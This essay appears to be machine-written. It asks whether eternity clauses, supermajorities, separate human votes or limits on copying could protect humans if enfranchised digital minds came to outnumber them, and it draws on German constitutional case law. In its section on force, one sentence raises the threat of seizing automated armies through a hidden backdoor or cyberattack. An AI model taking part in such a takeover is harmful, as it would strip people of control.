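# Unamendable constitutional clauses as protection against future digital majorities

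## What a digital majority would be and what entrenchment is meant to protect

An unamendable clause, or eternity clause, is a provision that the constitution itself says cannot be amended. France's constitution forbids amending the republican form of government, and Germany's Basic Law has a longer clause that protects human dignity and democracy. The drafters of these clauses had human majorities in mind, but some writers on artificial intelligence have since described a digital majority. If computer-based minds become citizens, and making another one costs little more than the hardware it runs on, humans could become a small minority of the voters in their own countries. One possible safeguard is to write guarantees for humans into constitutions while humans still have the votes, and to make those guarantees very hard or legally impossible to remove.

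A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have moral or political status. It could be an AI designed by engineers or an emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Philosophers disagree about what would qualify such a mind for citizenship. Most of the debate is about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) instead start from the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that a machine could have both without feeling anything, and that such a machine would have a claim to full political rights. They do not think any current system qualifies.

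Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject personhood for today's leading AI systems as unjustified and disastrous, partly because they doubt that present neural networks are conscious. By contrast, Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an AI named Emma whose mind closely resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma lives under laws and economic rules but may not vote, own property or make contracts, and Bradley and Saad count her exclusion as a wrong. Entrenchment matters most if their side prevails, because there is no digital majority to guard against if digital minds never get the vote.

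### How copying could change the electorate

A digital majority is an electorate in which enfranchised digital minds outnumber human voters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that the population of digital minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until some limit such as natural resources stopped it. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, and firms can keep building hardware as long as its earnings cover the cost of making it. Growth that would take a human population several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Each copy is also mature from the start, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and, in most countries, another eighteen years to reach voting age.

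Digital minds would probably cost little to maintain as well as to create. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month runs ten digital minds for a year. They apply this to universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone that is often proposed as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have an equal claim to the payment and keep multiplying, the money would soon run out unless the equal payment fell below what a human can live on, towards what a digital mind needs. Paying recipients according to how much they would benefit would not help humans either, since the same sum might support a digital mind for a year but a human for only a day.

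Shulman and Bostrom then argue that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a large majority to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. This claim gives rise to the constitutional problem. Humans would be very vulnerable to changes in transfers or property rights, because once machines do most of the work, people who can no longer sell their labour have to live on what they own or on what the state pays them.

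Digital minds need not vote as a bloc. Shulman and Bostrom expect great variety among them, with some differing from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Copies of a single mind are more worrying. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman write that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. The same technique could serve humans if builders made minds that favoured human protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that one vote per running AI would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. It is also unclear how to count the voters because, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe, a being that can split into duplicates and merge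 them again has no obvious number.

### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people on these questions in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Eighteen studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, 7 were professional forecasters, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience whose capacity to fare well or badly is at least roughly equal to a typical human's. This definition excludes the persons without feelings that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have in mind.

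The median participant gave a 73% chance that someone will create a digital mind at some point. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

For the questions about growth, participants had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system and that it arrived no later than 2040. They estimated how many years after that it would take for all digital minds together to match the "welfare capacity" (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of a given number of humans.

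| Collective welfare capacity equal to | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

According to the median answers, digital minds would match the world's roughly eight billion people between the fifth and tenth years. The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years.

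An election depends on the number of voters, not their welfare capacity. But the survey included only minds with at least roughly human capacity, so a total equal to a billion humans implies about a billion minds at most, and fewer if some have much more capacity than a human. Most participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years.

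Participants who expected fast growth pointed to the computing power that would already exist when the first digital mind arrived. In one argument, the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a trillion digital minds would need about 10<sup>27</sup>. The computing power used to train AI systems was growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms threefold, for a combined growth of nearly fourteenfold. At that rate, according to this argument, the world might have enough computing power for a trillion digital minds from the start. Growth in training runs is at best a rough guide to growth in the world's whole stock of chips. Other participants expected energy, capital, weak demand or government restrictions to limit the number of digital minds.

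These forecasts may be biased towards speed, for two reasons. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The forecasts also assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040, and if digital minds arrive that early, they are probably easy to make.

Participants expected public opinion to change much more slowly. Their median forecast was that 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds, such as self-ownership, ten years after the first such mind appeared. Only a tenth of participants expected a majority to do so. For basic protection from harm, the median forecast was 50%. The civil rights question did not cover voting rights separately, and support for those could well be lower. Together, the forecasts describe a period when digital minds are already very numerous but humans still cast all the votes.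 Anyone who wanted to entrench human guarantees would have to act before that period ended.

### Why ordinary law is not enough

No country gives AI systems a vote. In the United States they have no legal rights, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, AI Frontiers, 2026) lists them as Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), which objects that every such law closes the question of AI personhood permanently.

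That overstates what a statute can do, because a legislature that passes a law by simple majority can normally repeal it the same way. Alexander and Caviola see the main effect of the new laws as stopping judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. A later legislature could still quickly give digital minds the vote, and a legislature they had helped to elect could then repeal the statutes that protected humans. Durable protection would therefore have to be in the constitution.

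A constitution is the highest law of a state. It creates the offices of government, sets out how they are filled, and limits their powers. An amendment changes a constitution by a procedure in the constitution itself, and the authority to use that procedure is called the amending power. A replacement substitutes a new constitution for the old one, either by a procedure in the old text or by a revolution or convention that starts again without one. Many theorists hold that a people making a new constitution exercises a separate constituent power, which the old constitution cannot bind.

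Entrenchment means making a legal rule harder to change than ordinary law, or legally impossible to change. In New Zealand, Parliament can alter the voting age or the secret ballot only with a supermajority of three-quarters of all its members or a majority in a referendum. The United States Constitution uses a group-consent rule, under which no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate unless it agrees. An unamendable clause is the strongest form of entrenchment, since no amendment procedure can lawfully change it.

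In August 2026, Missouri voters considered Amendment 4, a proposal to require citizen-led amendments to the state constitution to pass in each of the state's eight congressional districts as well as statewide. At the time, a simple statewide majority was enough. *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments* (Lieb, 2026) reported that recent amendments on abortion rights, marijuana, sports betting and Medicaid would all have failed the proposed test. Under such a rule, voters in one district can stop what the other seven want. Entrenchment in general shifts power from people who want a change to people who can block it, and a human minority would want to be able to block changes.

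### Rights or a share of power

Humans could entrench two different things. One is a set of rights to life, property and subsistence. The other is a human power share, a fixed portion of political power that only humans hold, such as a number of seats, a legislative chamber or a veto.

A digital majority could respect human rights while giving up very little. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that gain far more well-being from them, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that the split is about 99.99% as good as the best outcome for someone who wants only to maximise total well-being. It could also be more than 90% as good as the best outcome for ordinary humans, because an economy run by digital minds would be so much richer than today's. Three years later, Bostrom and Shulman suggested that there is a plausible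 case for leaving present-day humanity in control of something like 10% of accessible resources and wealth, though it is weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone an excellent life. Humans could own that share without having any seats in a legislature.

Entrenched rights would need careful wording. A right to the same basic income as everyone else would not keep humans alive if that income fell to a digital mind's cost of living, so a subsistence guarantee has to be based on what a human body needs. A right to property gives little protection if the legislature can tax the property away. Even a well-drafted right depends on judges and officials to honour it, and in time they would answer to a mostly digital electorate or be digital minds themselves.

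A power share addresses that difficulty by letting humans defend their own rights, but it strains political equality far more, and the strain grows with the digital population. Suppose eight billion humans kept a third of the seats in a world legislature alongside a trillion digital minds. Each human vote would then weigh about 62 times as much as a digital one, and 125 times as much if the digital population doubled. By contrast, the cost of feeding the same eight billion people would not rise as the digital population grew.

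### Three meanings of "can always abolish it"

A common objection to such proposals is that a large enough majority can always abolish whatever a minority has written down. This objection conflates three claims that need different evidence.

A majority might be able to abolish a guarantee lawfully, depending on the text, how courts interpret it, and whether the constituent power is bound by the old constitution. Once digital minds cast 99% of the votes, a two-thirds requirement gives humans no lawful protection, but an unamendable clause might.

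A majority might instead abolish a guarantee in practice while formally complying with it. It could leave the text unchanged and appoint judges who read it narrowly, or declare that emulations of human brains are human and fill a chamber reserved for humans with them. That claim would be at least arguable, since some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought the line between humans and digital minds might stop mattering if most humans eventually became digital minds. The useful evidence about such tactics is how majorities have treated guarantees they disliked in the past.

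The last possibility is that a guarantee is overturned by force. Rulers today need soldiers, police and officials who are willing to obey them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that check. They also think such armies could make coups more likely, since someone might seize control of them through a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often as they have historically, but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. Constitutional wording cannot stop an army, whether or not a majority supports it. A digital majority without weapons might be unable to overturn a guarantee by force, but a small group in command of automated troops could do so before digital minds had cast any votes.

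## Voting rules that could keep a human veto

While humans still control the amending power, they could use it to give themselves a veto over later changes. They might require a supermajority for every amendment, require humans to approve certain amendments in a separate vote, or limit the votes that digital minds cast. A supermajority is the most familiar of these, and it is easy to calculate how large a digital electorate would have to be to defeat it.

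### How long a supermajority would last

Suppose an amendment needs a share *q* of all the votes in a referendum. *H* humans vote against it and *D* digital minds vote for it. The amendment passes once *D*/(*H* + *D*) reaches *q*, so humans can block it only while

*D* < *H* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

With a two-thirds requirement, *q*/(1 − *q*) equals 2, and the digital side wins when it has two voters for every human. The ratio rises to 3 at three-quarters, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The table below applies these ratios to eight billion humans, which overstates the number of human voters because it counts every child.

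| Share of votes needed to amend | Digital voters that suffice | Doublings from 1 billion | Time, at one doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 16 billion | 4.0 | 2.0 years |
| Three-quarters | 24 billion | 4.6 | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 72 billion | 6.2 | 3.1 years |
| 99% | 792 billion | 9.6 | 4.8 years |

In Caviola and Saad's median forecasts, the digital population grows from the equivalent of a billion humans to the equivalent of a trillion in five years, doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, requiring a 99% majority instead of two-thirds multiplies the number of digital voters needed by almost fifty but delays the point at which they could win by less than three years. Requiring 99.9% would add only another twenty months, by which time there would be about eight trillion digital voters.

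Very high thresholds also prevent humans from correcting their own mistakes. Under a 99% rule, slightly more than 1% of the vote can block an amendment, and digital minds would reach that share when they numbered about 81 million. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need four billion. If the drafters had tied a subsistence guarantee to the wrong price index, humans could still make up nearly the whole electorate and be unable to fix it without digital votes.

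### If either side is divided

The formula assumes that each side votes as a bloc. If a share *s* of humans supports the amendment and a share *d* of digital minds opposes it, the number of digital voters needed to pass it becomes *H* × (*q* − *s*)/(1 − *q* − *d*).

Disagreement among humans weakens the human veto modestly, but disagreement among digital minds can strengthen it far more. If all digital minds and a tenth of humans favour the amendment, a two-thirds rule stops protecting the veto at 13.6 billion digital voters, compared with 16 billion if all humans are opposed. If all humans and a tenth of digital minds are opposed, the rule holds until there are about 23 billion digital voters, or 40 billion if a fifth of digital minds are opposed. Once a third of digital minds are opposed, they can block the amendment without human help, however many digital voters there are. Under a 99%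 rule, opposition from one digital mind in a hundred would be enough.

A high threshold therefore looks much better if digital minds are as varied as Shulman and Bostrom expect, but whoever pays for copies can change the proportions. If 32 billion of 40 billion digital voters support an amendment, and the other eight billion oppose it along with all eight billion humans, the supporters have exactly two-thirds of the vote. Doubling only the supporters would raise their share to 80%. Humans could respond by paying for copies of sympathetic minds, but the side with more hardware would win.

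### Supermajorities of representatives

Most constitutions do not put every amendment to a referendum, and a supermajority of representatives can be a much weaker requirement than a supermajority of voters. Under the usual route in Article V of the United States Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment, and then the legislatures or special conventions of three-quarters of the states, now 38 out of 50, must ratify it. Each state counts equally, whatever its population.

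If digital minds slightly outnumbered humans in every electoral district and voted together, they could elect every member of Congress and of every state legislature. A little over half of the voters could then satisfy all of Article V's supermajorities. On the worldwide figures above, humans would lose their veto under a constitution of this kind at just over eight billion digital voters instead of 24 billion. Proportional representation would largely remove the problem, because each group's share of seats would roughly match its share of votes.

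Humans could still block an amendment to the US Constitution by keeping control of the legislatures in 13 states. But a digital mind can run in any data centre, so if the law treated the location of the hardware as the voter's residence, the hardware's owners could choose which states had digital majorities.

### A separate human vote

A group-consent rule protects a group regardless of its size. The best-known example is the proviso at the end of Article V of the U.S. Constitution, under which no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming had fewer than 600,000 people at the 2020 census and California had more than 39 million, yet each has two senators. California could not change that by growing, and the other 49 states could not change it without Wyoming's consent, however large their majority.

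A constitution might provide that no amendment to a listed set of guarantees takes effect unless a majority of human voters approves it in a separate ballot. Because digital votes would not count in that ballot, eight billion humans would have the same veto against 16 trillion digital voters as against 16 billion. The rest of the constitution could remain fairly easy to amend, which is a considerable advantage over requiring 99% approval for every amendment.

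Such a rule can also fail through dilution, because Article V guarantees the states equal votes in the Senate but no fixed share of power. Congress has admitted 37 more states without needing any state's consent under this clause, so each of the original 13 now has two senators out of 100 instead of two out of 26. The clause also does not protect the Senate's powers, so an amendment that reduced the Senate to an advisory body would arguably leave every state's suffrage equal. A human chamber would need protection for its powers as well as its seats. Outnumbered groups that have held such chambers, seats and vetoes in the past have had mixed success in keeping them.

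A human consent rule also needs protection from repeal. Legal scholars disagree about whether Americans could first repeal the equal-suffrage proviso and then take away a state's senators, since the proviso does not expressly cover itself. Drafters of a human consent rule could avoid that argument by listing the rule among the provisions it protects.

Consent can also be genuine and still leave people badly off. A digital majority could offer to enrich 51% of humans if they voted to end the guarantees of the other 49%, or it might simply persuade them to do so. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might be able to persuade humans easily, and they suggest restricting human exposure to such systems or requiring a guardian AI as an intermediary. Drafters could require two-thirds or more of humans to consent, which would make both tactics harder. They could also give each person a guarantee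 that nobody else can waive.

### Who would count as human

States are easy to identify because they have borders, governments and places on an official list. Humans are also easy to identify today, but a consent rule meant to last for centuries would have to deal with people who change what they are made of.

A person might have her brain scanned and continue as an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman hold that this can count as survival, much as waking from a coma does. On that view, she is still the person who had a human vote the day before, and it is hard to see why she should lose it. But an emulation can be copied, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If each copy had a human vote, one uploaded person with a little over eight billion copies could, without breaking the rule, outvote all the biological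 humans in the ballot meant to protect them.

Lawmakers seem inclined towards a biological test. The California Law Review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, found that American states use genetics to decide who counts as a legal person. They first did this in laws that treat embryos as persons, then extended the idea to AI. A genetic test would exclude emulations, since software has no genome, and include a person with a brain implant. But it would also include a person who did nearly all of her thinking on an external computer, and someone would have to decide how much genetic editing a human line could undergo before it stopped being human.

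A register of births would probably be more workable than a definition of human nature, because officials would only have to check whether a person or the person's parents appeared on it. The register would still need a rule for emulations. The safest rule for biological humans would let an uploaded person keep one vote in total, however many copies she made, though its effect would depend on how a court or agency applied it.

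### Capping creation and sharing votes

A constitution could restrain the growth of the digital vote instead of strengthening the human veto. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such restrictions by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities as digital minds. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely limit how fast anyone could do this, if only because their welfare systems would otherwise go bankrupt. They might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits.

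Permits are better than bonds for preserving a human veto. A bond ensures that someone can support the new mind, but a rich political movement could afford a great many bonds. A fixed number of permits limits the electorate directly. If the constitution sets the limit low enough, humans also keep enough votes to block any amendment that would raise it. Suppose amendments need two-thirds of the votes in a referendum, eight billion humans can vote, and the constitution caps the digital electorate at ten billion. Digital voters would outnumber humans but have only about 56% of the vote, so they could not raise the cap if humans united against it.

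The cap would be much harder to enforce than to write. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a society with digital minds would have to monitor what happens on privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. They also suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds, which would reduce the incentive to make them. Immigration law would have to apply a national cap too, because minds created abroad could arrive over a network in the time it takes to send a file.

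Shulman and Bostrom's other proposal would let minds copy themselves freely without gaining voting power. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they argue, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most voting clones. One way to prevent this is to make the creator share its vote with its copies. A mind that made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. A million original minds and their copies would cast a million votes in total, however many copies they made. If eight billion humans also voted, that would be a little over 0.01% of all votes.

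In theory, this is the most attractive of the limits, because it applies the same principle to everyone and does not require the state to prevent any mind from existing. It could also cover uploaded humans. It fits Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related AI instances may share rights and responsibilities, just as a human at fifty is answerable for what she did at forty.

A rule that makes copies share one vote is weak because someone who wants more votes does not have to make copies. A company could train a new mind from scratch to hold the same opinions, or copy an existing one and alter it slightly. If the law used a similarity test, builders would make minds just different enough to pass. An ancestry test would cover the altered copies, but it would also treat all the descendants of one original as a single voter forever. It would be odd for two copies to still have half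 a vote each after thirty years of separate lives, when they might have less in common than human twins do.

A waiting period, such as eighteen years before a copy gets a full vote, could soften this. The law would have to specify calendar years, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a digital mind would live through eighteen subjective years in less than a week. Even counted in calendar years, the wait would only postpone the digital majority, since the copies would all eventually reach voting age and more would follow.

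### Persons who split and merge

All of these rules require officials to count digital voters, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt is possible. "One person, one vote" assumes that persons are separate and easy to count, and that each citizen remains one individual over time. This is nearly always true of humans, but an artificial person could split and merge at will, or restore itself from an earlier saved state. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes such an entity should have in a fair election.

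Elections would be hard to administer if digital minds could split and merge. If a mind split into a thousand duplicates the day before a vote and merged them again the day after, vote-sharing would handle the case, because the duplicates would divide a single vote. It works less well when two minds with separate origins merge. If the merged mind kept both votes, one person would have twice the vote of another. If it lost one, minds would have a political reason to delay merging until after polling day. It is also unclear whether an inactive copy saved on a disk should count as an absent voter or just a file.

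An electoral authority could issue a fixed number of voting credentials and track these instead of persons. A person who split would not gain a new credential, and two persons who merged would have to surrender one. This would make the count definite, but it would no longer measure the number of persons. That may be enough for a human veto, which depends on the number of votes, but it is less satisfactory as an account of political equality.

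Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject extending human rights unchanged to artificial persons, and tentatively favour working out new principles for a society with very different kinds of persons. One possibility they raise is that humans and artificial persons might relate as two peoples do, each with its own constitution and some agreed points of contact. Humans would then need no special veto inside their own constitution, since only humans would vote under it, but they would depend on an agreement with a much larger neighbour.

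### Refusing the vote

The simplest way to prevent a digital majority is never to give digital minds the vote. Whether that could be just is a separate question. Four US states have already gone much further than refusing a vote by banning AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, most recently, Tennessee. In November, Hoel and Aguirre still counted four or more states with a ban and called the situation unstable.

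Idaho's law, the first of these, predates ChatGPT and also covers environmental features, inanimate objects and animals. AI was an afterthought, since the law's supporters were mostly reacting to the "rights of nature" movement, which seeks legal standing for rivers and ecosystems. The same concern shaped a bill in Washington state, introduced a few months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. According to The Regulatory Review, that bill would deny legal status to AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri use the same list of eleven categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

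Newer bills are mainly about AI. The post *can ai be conscious in ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills in all twelve states that have considered them, lists among the motives religious belief, fear that companies will blame their software for harm, and child safety. It reports almost no organised opposition. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that AI systems have no consciousness or self-awareness, but it may not pass soon. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to regulate AI before the legislature's December deadline. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability.

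Bans on AI personhood are broader than a human veto requires, because a legal person need not have the vote. Corporations are legal persons that can own property and make contracts, but they do not vote. A state could give AI systems a similar status, so that courts could hold them liable, and still keep them off the electoral roll. Alexander and Caviola argue in AI Frontiers that a ban on AI voting alone would better address the fear that one company could mass-produce voters, though they also suggest that taking part in elections might help to align AI agents with human civic norms. Personhood bans are also weaker than a veto requires, and may not even keep AI systems from exercising corporate rights. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself.

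They are weaker because they are ordinary statutes, which a later majority can repeal. None has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, which would force another look at the science. Courts may also intervene. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026.

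A constitutional ban on digital voting would be harder to repeal than a statutory one, and while it held, only humans could vote to repeal it. The ban could still fail if enough humans changed their minds. Opponents of digital suffrage would have to win every time the question came up, because after a single loss, digital voters would take part in any later decision about whether they should keep the vote.

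## What Germany's eternity clause protects

An unamendable clause, unlike a supermajority rule, legally binds a majority of any size. Roznai (2017), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, found such clauses in 17% of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. The best known is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution, which united Germany still uses. No German court has applied it to digital minds, but the Federal Constitutional Court's rulings on phone taps, foreign voters and the European Union give a fair idea of how far it would protect a human minority.

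### What the clause covers

Under Article 79(2), an amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the 16 German states sit. That currently means 420 of 630 members and 46 of 69 votes. No referendum is needed. More than 60 amendments have passed since 1949, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany*.

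About 60 million humans can vote in German federal elections. Seats in the Bundestag are roughly proportional to votes, so digital citizens who voted together could win the two-thirds majority needed there for an amendment once they numbered about 120 million. An amendment also needs two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which gives small Länder extra weight. The seven smallest have only about a seventh of the population but 24 votes, just enough to block an amendment. Humans could use that veto only if they kept control of enough Länder governments.

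Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into Länder, the principle that the Länder take part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, obliges the state to respect and protect it, and commits the German people to human rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state and makes the people the source of all state authority. It also binds legislators to the constitution, and officials and judges to the law.

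Article 79(3) lists Articles 1 and 20 but none of the articles between them, which contain most of the basic rights, including life, free speech, privacy and property. An amendment can restrict or delete one of these rights unless the change also damages dignity or another listed principle. The clause also requires Germany to have Länder, but it does not protect any particular one. Three in the south-west merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952.

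### What a clause could have changed in 1933

The drafters had the collapse of Germany's previous democracy in mind, as Garlicki and Roznai note in *Introduction* (2019), which opens a journal issue on unamendable provisions in Europe. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, two-thirds of the Reichstag members present could pass an amendment if two-thirds of all members attended. Most constitutional lawyers thought such a majority could change anything. Carl Schmitt was the best-known dissenter. As Roznai explains, he distinguished the constitution, meaning a people's fundamental political decisions, from the individual provisions of its text. In his view, an amendment could change the provisions, but it could not abolish the right to vote or turn a republic into a monarchy.

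On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. Police had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries filled the building. The 444 votes were still more than two-thirds of all 647 members, so the Act would have passed even if every absent deputy had voted against it. It would also have met the stricter count in today's Article 79(2), which requires two-thirds of all Bundestag members, not just of those present.

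An eternity clause would have made the Enabling Act unlawful. That might have mattered, because historians of the Nazi seizure of power, notably Karl Dietrich Bracher, have stressed how far the appearance of legality discouraged resistance from people who might have resisted an open coup. A civil servant with doubts could at least have cited the clause. But the clause is much less likely to have stopped Hitler. The Act itself barred the cabinet from interfering with the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) as institutions, or with the powers of the president. The government still abolished the Reichsrat within eleven months, and Hitler took over the presidency six months after that. No court intervened, and Schmitt had joined the Nazi party in May 1933.

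Kommers (2000), in *The Basic Law*, describes the 1949 constitution as a rejection of Weimar's parliamentary supremacy. Its drafters barred parliament from changing some principles and created a constitutional court to enforce that limit. They also required every amendment to change the text expressly, because Weimar majorities had often passed laws that departed from the constitution without changing its wording.

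### How much of a principle an amendment can remove

In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and phone calls. The new text allowed the state to monitor people for security reasons without telling them, and to replace their right to go to court with review by a body that parliament appointed. The government of Hesse and a group of judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged the amendment. The outline of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Wiretapping Judgment* (1970) lists their main grounds as human dignity, access to the courts and the separation of powers.

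The Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. According to the majority, Article 79(3) is meant to stop anyone from using formally legal amendments to destroy the constitutional order. They held that an amendment does not "affect" a principle if it respects the principle in general and modifies it only for a special situation, for evidently good reasons. The majority also read the new text as requiring the authorities to inform people of the surveillance once doing so would no longer endanger its purpose. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the German judges struck down only one rule in the implementing statute, which had ruled out notification even when it was harmless.

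Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), in their *Dissenting Opinion*, would have annulled the amendment. They thought its wording plainly allowed the state to keep people uninformed, and that judges should not save it through interpretation when deciding whether it could be part of the constitution at all. Their dissent was the first the Court published, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's timeline. Fabian von Schlabrendorff had particular reason to worry about what states do legally, because he was, as the weekly Jungle World notes, one of the few survivors of the 20 July 1944 plot to kill Hitler.

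The dissenters made the stronger argument, at least if the clause is meant to protect a weak minority, because a digital majority that wanted to restrict human rights would surely call the position of the few remaining humans a special situation.

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the Federal Constitutional Court was stricter about dignity but still upheld the 1998 amendment to Article 13, which let police bug the homes of people suspected of particularly serious crimes, normally with a warrant from three judges. The majority held that dignity protects a core of private life, such as intimate talk with family, and that no public interest can outweigh it, however serious the crime. If police overhear such a conversation, they must stop listening, delete the recording and make no use of it. The judges upheld the amendment because they read it as authorising only surveillance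 that respected this core. They found parts of the implementing law unconstitutional and gave parliament until June 2005 to fix them.

Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, wanted to annul the amendment itself. They argued that nobody can know whether a conversation is intimate without listening to it first, so the intrusion has already happened by the time the police stop listening. They also thought judges should take amendments literally, because the eternity clause is there to prevent gradual erosion. They wrote that people had grown so used to surveillance that a strict reading was now needed "not to resist the beginnings, but to resist a bitter ending".

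The Court has given amendments more room on rights further from the core of dignity. In 1991 it upheld an amendment that barred the return of property confiscated in the Soviet occupation zone between 1945 and 1949. In 1996 it upheld severe limits on the right to asylum and added that parliament could abolish that right by amendment. The drafters of 1949, some of whom had been refugees, had made asylum a basic right.

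The Court has apparently never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3). This could mean that the clause is weak, or that it works so well that nobody proposes the amendments it would prohibit. A comparative study by Ali Acar, summarised by Garlicki and Roznai, suggests another possible explanation. It found that where democracy has no serious problems, courts have either declined to review the substance of amendments or never struck one down. German two-thirds majorities have usually needed the support of rival mainstream parties, which had little interest in abolishing democracy. It is unknown how the Court would treat a majority that wanted to abolish it.

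The judges have repeatedly upheld amendments while narrowing their scope. This helps a minority somewhat, because a core of protection survives even when the text changes. But the minority has to trust the judges to define that core correctly.

### Equal votes are part of the unamendable core

The Federal Constitutional Court explained most fully what democracy means under the clause in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers. The judges approved the treaty and an accompanying amendment, but blocked ratification until a new statute gave the German parliament a larger role in EU decisions. According to Bieber's *An Association of Sovereign States*, the court extended the eternity clause's limits on European integration without finding that the treaty breached them.

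The Court traced the right to free and equal participation in public authority to human dignity. Every German citizen of voting age who has not forfeited the vote has the right to an equal share in exercising state power. No amendment can remove this right, and no competing interest can outweigh it. Citizens must never be subject to a political authority that they can neither escape nor influence on free and equal terms.

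This is a strong guarantee for humans outnumbered by digital minds. No majority, however large, could lawfully take away their votes or count each one as half a vote. But the Court described majority rule in equally strong terms, saying that binding decisions must rest on the freely formed will of the majority and that a parliamentary majority stands for a majority of the people. If digital minds are citizens, the same passages guarantee them equal votes and entitle their majority to govern.

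The judgment also requires an opposition with a realistic chance of coming to power. This requirement probably wouldn't help humans who argued that they would never have such a chance, because the Court was describing fair competition between parties, in which the losers can persuade people and try again. It did not promise any group of citizens that its candidates would sometimes win. Humans who could campaign freely and form coalitions with some of the digital voters would have what the judgment requires, even if they lost every election for a century.

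### Whether digital minds could belong to "the people"

Article 20, under which all state authority comes from the people, seems to offer opponents of digital suffrage a stronger argument. If "the people" means the human population of Germany, letting software vote would give part of that authority to outsiders. The Court faced a similar dispute about human voters in 1990.

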